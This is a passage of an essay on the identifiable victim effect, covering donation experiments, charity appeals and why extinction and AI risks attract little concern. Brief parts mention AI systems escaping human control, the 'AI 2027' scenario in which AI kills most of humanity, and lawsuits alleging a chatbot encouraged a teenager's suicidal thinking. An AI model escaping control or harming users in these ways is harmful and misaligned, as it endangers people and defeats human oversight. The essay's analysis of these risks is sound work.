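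A defender of equal treatment can use the same reasoning to support prevention by moving the decision to an earlier date. Before anyone fell ill, each of the million people had, say, a 1-in-a-million chance of becoming the patient and a 5-in-a-million chance of dying from the other risk. Every one of them would have been safer under a policy of spending the money on prevention. Contractualists can answer that the decision has to be justified to people as they are now, and the patient now has a complaint that nobody had before. But then the right choice depends on when it is made, and a health service that promised everyone prevention last year would have to break its promise as soon as one person fell ill. Frick allows the total good to outweigh these individual claims, so even he can choose prevention if it would avert enough expected deaths.

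In the closely related argument from concentrated harm, the patient bears the whole loss alone, whereas a million people share a small risk of the kind people accept every day for money or convenience. But each of the five who die will lose as much as the patient would have lost, and, as Viscusi pointed out, every statistical victim eventually becomes an identified one. Suppose the danger came from a rare gene that exactly five of the million carry without knowing it. Those five face certain death, just as the patient does, although as far as anyone can tell each of the million still faces a risk of 5 in a million. Anyone who gives the patient priority has to say whether the carriers' claims are weak or strong. If they are weak, the patient's advantage comes from what other people know, and if they are strong, the patient has no advantage over the carriers.

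The philosopher Caspar Hare, who wrote about obligations to "merely statistical people" in 2012, has raised the possibility that for some risks there is no fact about whom a policy would have saved. For example, cleaner air might have prevented five deaths in a city even if it isn't true of any particular resident who died that it would have saved them. If so, nobody can complain that the government let them die. That is a problem for a morality built on individual complaints, but five more people are still dead, and it is hard to see why they should count for less because nobody can tell which five they are.

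The argument from solidarity is that a society abandons one of its members when it lets a known person die whom it could help. Most of the Citizens Council thought that society would be diminished if the health service never stepped in. The Independent quotes one member who recalled the response to the Asian tsunami: "We felt better about ourselves as a society." This is a real benefit, but it goes to the rescuers. The five people who would die without prevention belong to the same society, and solidarity that reaches only its visible members is limited. The argument is stronger where spending the money elsewhere would save fewer lives or none.

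Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, began by thinking that the preference for identified victims had no moral force. Arguments on both sides, some about consequences and some not, persuaded him that reasonable people can disagree about it. *Identified versus Statistical Lives*, which Daniels edited with Glenn Cohen and Nir Eyal in 2015, collects conflicting views on the question. In the example here, the case for the five seems stronger, since the arguments for the patient depend either on who happens to be known or on when the decision is made. With one expected death on each side, it would be much closer. Daniels asks how policy should account for such disagreement, and NICE's refusal to follow a vote of 21 to 6 is one answer. That refusal is defensible only if NICE gives its reasons openly, because the patients who lose from its decisions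 could reasonably have wanted a different rule.

### Batkid and the "second best" defence of poster children

Private donors don't have to justify their choices, and one use of their money can often do more than five times as much good as another. In November 2013 the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, turned parts of San Francisco into Gotham City for Miles Scott, a five-year-old in remission from leukaemia who wanted to be Batman. Thousands of people came to cheer for "Batkid". A month later the philosopher Peter Singer wrote in the *Washington Post* that an average wish cost the charity $7,500, and that spending the same amount on malaria bed nets could save at least two or three children.

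Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, cite a 2015 estimate that preventing one death from malaria costs $3,340, so $7,500 would prevent about 2.2 deaths. Singer's criticism is the basic argument of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. If a child's life is worth the same everywhere, and saving one costs far less in some places than in others, donors should give where saving a life costs least. Batkid's wish is easier to criticize than Coby Howard's treatment because the wish was not medical, and the objections from the patient's point of view barely apply when the choice is between a wonderful day for one child and the lives of two others.

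After their experiments with Rokia, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic suggested a practical defence of appeals built around a poster child. Ideally people would give according to need, but identified victims may draw money that would otherwise not be given at all, so such appeals could be the second-best option. Their finding that teaching people about the bias mainly reduced gifts to Rokia supported this. However, the defence holds only if the poster child brings in extra money, and the larger studies since then have found little or no advantage. It also assumes that reasoning can't persuade people to give that extra money.

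Lindauer's team, which included Singer and Slovic, tested that assumption on 975 American adults. Each had a chance of winning $100 and stated how much of it they would give to a global poverty charity rated among the best by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Some first read an appeal with a photograph of one needy child, modelled on Rokia's. Others read a version of Singer's 1972 "shallow pond" argument that, since you would save a drowning child in front of you even at some cost, distance is no excuse for letting another child die. The text also included a proposed evolutionary explanation for why people favour those nearby, which gives no reason to think the preference justified. Two groups read both appeals, and one read neither.

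| Appeal | Participants | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 196 | $35.66 |
| Argument | 197 | $41.83 |
| Child's photograph | 200 | $45.51 |
| Argument, then photograph | 187 | $47.40 |
| Photograph, then argument | 195 | $43.94 |

The photograph raised donations by $9.85 and the argument by $6.17. The evidence for the argument's effect is weaker than it looks, because Lindauer and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only an increase as evidence. The p-value of .036 would be about .07 in an ordinary two-tailed test, and the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The $3.68 difference between the photograph and the argument was not significant either, but given the spread of donations, it could plausibly be anything from a $3 advantage for the argument to a $10 advantage for the photograph, so the experiment doesn't establish that the two work equally well. It also didn't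 measure the identifiable victim effect, because it had no appeal based on statistics, and the pond argument begins with one drowning child.

One result counts against the worry that reasoning weakens sympathy. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic had found that adding statistics to Rokia's story reduced donations, but adding a moral argument to the photograph caused no detectable fall. Arguments for helping seem to affect donors differently from statistics.

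Donations in every group also went to the same kind of charity. Singer objected to how donations were spent, whereas the second-best defence concerns how to raise them. A fundraiser can put one child's photograph on an appeal for bed nets and spend the donations where they save the most lives. Spending $7,500 on a single wish is defensible on these grounds only if the donors would not have given the money to anything better. None of these experiments measured whether people gave less to other charities afterwards.

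## From one sick child to all of humanity: group size, extinction and AI risk

Erlandsson's participants mostly chose to treat three patients rather than one when they could see both projects. Charities usually describe one project at a time, and Kogut and Ritov (2005) found in *The "Identified Victim" Effect* that a single child can then attract more money than eight. They gave 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem a story about either one sick child or eight, whose lives depended on a new drug. In both versions, donors had to raise 1,500,000 shekels (about $300,000) for the treatment to happen. Saving each of the eight therefore cost 187,500 shekels, an eighth of the cost of saving the single child.

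Some students learned nothing more about the children. Others learned their age, their age and names, or their age and names and also saw a photograph. The researchers cut the pictures of single children from a group portrait of all eight, so the same faces appeared in both versions. The table shows the average amount, in shekels, that students said they would give.

| What students knew | One child | Eight children |
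|---|---|---|
| Only that they were ill | 47.17 | 44.11 |
| Age | 26.45 | 46.97 |
| Age and name | 73.19 | 44.74 |
| Age, name and photograph | 83.90 | 43.48 |

With a photograph, one child attracted nearly twice as much money as all eight together. This is the singularity effect, a greater willingness to help one identified victim than a group of identified victims. Strictly, even the nameless children were identified victims, because they were particular children already in hospital. Donors were told more about the children in some cases than in others, and this affected gifts to one child but did not reliably affect gifts to eight. The averages are noisy because each comes from about 30 students. Adding only that the child was two years old lowered the average gift from 47 to 26 shekels, for no obvious reason, though the difference was not statistically significant.

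Kogut and Ritov thought that people form a coherent impression of one person but not of a group, and so feel more distress for one. In their second study, with 112 students, distress averaged 5.3 on a seven-point scale for a single child with a name and photograph, and between 4.0 and 4.4 in the other conditions. Identifying details raised average gifts to one child from 36.1 to 52.9 shekels and lowered gifts to the group from 45.4 to 29.9. The fall in group gifts was not statistically reliable on its own, but it accounts for almost half of the difference between the two effects, and the theory predicts no change for groups. In a third study, which used real money, students who had just earned ten shekels gave an average of 6.37 to one child and 3.22 to eight (78 students, p < .001).

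FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* lists one replication, by Majumder and colleagues (2024), and records it as failed. They repeated the second study online and analyzed responses from 1,835 Americans after exclusions. They found no detectable effect on donations or distress from the number of children, the identifying details, or the combination of the two. The sample was large enough to detect an effect far smaller than the original one.

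However, a weakness of the replication is that participants imagined having earned $5 and could give only whole dollars up to that sum, whereas the Israeli students could name any amount. The average was about $3 in every condition, and in one condition about 36% gave the full $5, so some people may have wanted to give a single child more than the scale allowed. But participants still gave less when the children were Russian than when they were American, so although the ceiling could have hidden a small singularity effect, it probably didn't hide one as large as the original. No one has yet directly repeated the study with real shekels.

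### Help that falls and help that fails to rise

If gifts drop between one child and eight, they might keep dropping as the numbers grow. Compassion fade is a decline in feeling or help as the number of people in need rises. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) tested whether it begins with the second child. They told Swedish students about Rokia, a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or both children. Hypothetical gifts averaged 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. When 168 students could give away 70 kronor they had just earned, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5. The paper reports p < .05 for the real gifts using a one-tailed test, but an ordinary two-tailed test gives about .10.

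In another of their experiments, 107 students looked at one, two or eight children at a time while electrodes recorded activity in the cheek muscles used in smiling. Donations fell from 24.9 to 23.4 to 21.3 kronor, and activity in the smiling muscles fell too. Västfjäll and colleagues took this as a sign that giving to one child feels good and that this feeling weakens as the number of children grows. *Helping one or helping many?* (Butts and colleagues, 2019), the largest pooled analysis, combined 41 studies with 13,259 participants and also found that larger groups received less help. Donors expected to feel less good about helping a larger group and thought they would achieve less, but group size had no significant effect on their concern for the victims.

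Publication bias may have inflated this average too. Two of the researchers behind compassion fade, Slovic and Västfjäll, later helped run a much larger experiment that did not find it. In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022) showed 1,177 Americans either one or eight children from Darfur, the region of Sudan where civil war had displaced millions. Participants felt more compassion for the eight children, but hypothetical donations did not differ significantly between the two groups.

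Outside the laboratory, Meier (2023), in *Compassion for all*, studied more than 60,000 appeals on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, where donors see many appeals at once. Among appeals in the same category with similar descriptions, he found that showing more people in the main picture either made no difference or was associated with more money raised. According to a summary by the philanthropy research network ERNOP (2025), the gain was about $25 for each additional person, with a peak at six. However, Meier counted the people pictured, and that number often differs from the number of people the appeal will help.

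The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton coined the term psychic numbing in his work on survivors of Hiroshima. Slovic later used it for the failure of feeling to grow with the number of lives at stake. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), he compared it to the senses. A light four times as intense may look only twice as bright, because perceived brightness grows roughly with the square root of intensity. If the value people put on saving N lives followed the same rule, it would be

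value = N^0.5,

so 100 lives would count for ten times as much as one, and the 88th life saved would add only about a twentieth as much as the first (√88 − √87 ≈ 0.05). On this curve, help never falls. It rises more and more slowly. Slovic thought this too mild to explain why governments and the public had stood by during genocides, and he proposed that compassion can collapse altogether, perhaps beginning with the second victim.

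The evidence for flattening is better than the evidence for collapse, but it is also mixed. In 1997, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated two of the 1997 experiments in *Numbing or sensitization?* (2021), with 4,799 people in total. Two attempts at one experiment found numbing again, but three attempts at the other found the opposite, a preference for saving a smaller proportion of those at risk. When Kogut and Ritov let people choose between one child and the other seven, 69% chose the seven, according to Slovic, so people can evidently take the number of victims into account when they compare the groups directly.

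### The argument about extinction and AI

Existential risks are threats of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control. One explanation for why so little is spent on preventing them is that they have no identifiable victims. The harm hasn't happened yet, so nobody can name the people who would die in an AI catastrophe, and on many views most of the people extinction would harm are not yet born. They are like the hospital patients in Schelling's essay, but more numerous and further away. In "The Tragedy of the Uncommons" (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener named "mass numbing" as one of three reasons why societies neglect rare global catastrophes, along with the lack of recent examples and the weakness of legal deterrents.

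The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had collected much of the relevant psychology earlier, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). In one experiment he describes, people would pay $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. In another study, a 600-fold increase in the danger from drinking water only quadrupled what people would pay to remove it. He added that people who would be horrified to hear that their child had cancer "will discuss the extinction of humanity with perfect calm." He called this an anecdotal observation and noted that nobody had done experiments on the psychology of existential risk. His evidence concerns insensitivity to numbers, and his references include none of the identifiable victim experiments.

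*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports some of the missing experiments. In a sample of 183 Americans, 78% thought human extinction would be bad. The researchers then used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, said which step down was worse. Parfit thought the step from 80% to 100% was much worse, because humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but extinction would end its whole future. The table shows how many people agreed with him in samples of the British and American public.

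| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but survivors' descendants would have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long term unless prompted. This supports the part of the argument about the unborn, but it is evidence against the rest, because the victims who held participants' attention were billions of people without names or faces. The majority's answer doesn't look like numbness either. The first step adds four times as many deaths as the second, so anyone who simply counts deaths will find it worse. Moral philosophers disagree about whether the unborn should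 count as losing something, and people who think they shouldn't are not making an emotional error.

### Does the lack of victims explain the neglect?

The donation experiments give the argument little support, because identifying a victim has at most a tiny average effect on giving. An effect that small can't explain most of a worldwide failure to prepare. Named victims might still matter more in politics, where journalists and legislators rely on personal stories and testimony, but showing that would require evidence from politics.

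Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 63% of an American sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. But when a second sample ranked it against seven other causes, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The survey did not name a victim for any of these causes. Participants may have been thinking of a sick relative or a homeless neighbour, but the ranking could equally reflect familiarity, or the fact that poverty is certain and happening now.

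Uncertainty about the risk could also explain why people don't put preventing extinction first, though their answers don't suggest outright disbelief. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, close to the 6% that Coleman and colleagues cite from a survey of 80 experts. Most people set a higher threshold for making prevention the top priority, with a median of 30%. In a further experiment with 1,000 people, half first considered a risk to everyone in a city of one million, a version of unit asking. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5% but did not detectably change participants' priorities. Neither did a short course in multiplying probabilities by stakes. Stated probabilities may therefore have little to do with how people rank causes.

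People may neglect extinction risk for reasons that don't depend on the lack of an identifiable victim. Distance in time could matter more. Schubert and colleagues cite two older surveys in which a slight majority did not expect humanity to die out at all, and most of the others thought it would take at least 500 years. Prevention is also a public good. Countries benefit from it even if they pay nothing, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. Yudkowsky also points to the bystander effect. In a 1969 experiment, 75% of people sitting alone reported smoke coming under a door, but only 10% did so when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Similarly, people who see nobody alarmed about AI may conclude that there is nothing to be alarmed about.

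Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) found that people care more when the victims make up a larger share of those at risk. Extinction would kill everyone in the reference group, so their account implies that it should cause more concern than almost any other hazard, which is the opposite of the argument. At the median American estimate, each person's risk is 0.05, a hundred times the 0.0005 in their example of 25 deaths among 50,000 people. This is an inference from their theory, which they tested on yogurt and road safety, not extinction. If it is right, the low ranking of extinction is evidence that some other factor outweighs the effect of the reference group, or that the 1997 account doesn't apply to extinction.

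### Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine and the laws on chatbots

Some harms from AI do have named victims. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denies responsibility. In September 2025, Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified before a US Senate subcommittee.

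California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 the following month. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is a machine and suggest taking a break. Families can sue over violations.

In 2025, Congress passed a law on sexual deepfakes, fake images that AI can produce from ordinary photographs. Teenage victims had campaigned for it under their own names. Bills on the most capable AI models, whose possible victims nobody can name, have made less progress. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals that would let the federal government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

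The contrast fits the argument but does not show that identification caused the laws. State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, after the Setzer lawsuit but before Adam Raine died, so Raine's death could at most have helped it pass. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots, even though the same victims' cases supported it. Two weeks earlier he had signed SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people. No such incident had happened, so the bill had no bereaved family to speak for it. Break reminders also cost companies far less than a regulator with the power to stop a release, which could explain the difference in Congress even if sympathy played no part.

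The chatbot cases also differ from the charity experiments in whom they help. SB 243 came too late to help Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine, so it protects only statistical victims, the teenagers who might come to harm later. The two boys served as examples of a danger, much as the dead girl did in Moche and colleagues' appeal for other children. Her parents' letter lowered donations to that appeal.

### Giving a future catastrophe a face

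People who want existential risks to get more attention have tried to make them concrete. The best-known attempt for AI is "AI 2027", a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company month by month as its systems take over AI research, and in one of two endings the AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons. US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it, but this does not show that it changed policy. The scenario describes events vividly but does not identify a victim, and the experiments on vividness give little reason to expect vividness alone to have much effect.

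Detail also has a drawback, because each addition makes the whole scenario less likely. Yudkowsky recalls making up overly detailed scenarios before he realised this. If a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance that all of them happen is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Readers may find the detailed story more believable than the bare claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, even though the story is necessarily less probable.

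Climate campaigners have brought lawsuits with named plaintiffs. In *Held v. Montana*, 16 young residents challenged a state law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gas emissions when they approved projects. They won in 2023, and the state's supreme court upheld the ruling in 2024. But American courts generally require a plaintiff who has suffered an injury, so the lawyers would have needed named people even if judges felt no sympathy for them. Also in 2024, in a case against Switzerland, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an association of older women but rejected the claims of four individual members because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough.

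Västfjäll and colleagues tried another remedy, presenting a group as a unit. Students offered an average of 20.0 kronor to eight unrelated children and 32.1 to the same eight when they appeared in one photograph as a family, about the same as the 31.8 they offered to a single child. The experiment had only 131 participants across five conditions, and a result for eight siblings may not extend to eight billion people. Schubert and colleagues' experiments with a reminder about the long future used larger samples, and the reminder worked without an individual victim, but it changed judgements about which outcome is worse, not what anyone paid or voted for.

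The remaining approach is to use present-day incidents, such as the chatbot deaths, as warnings of worse to come. The objection is that people respond to a vivid case by focusing on that case and whatever would have prevented it. Critics of existential-risk campaigns have long complained of the reverse, that talk of extinction distracts from harms already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that complaint in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025 as "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms". Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout.

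The survey evidence therefore suggests that attention may be less scarce than both camps fear. Legislators' time is scarcer, and a law modelled on a particular death will mostly address deaths of that kind. SB 243 may well protect lonely teenagers, but reminding users to take a break every three hours won't stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon.
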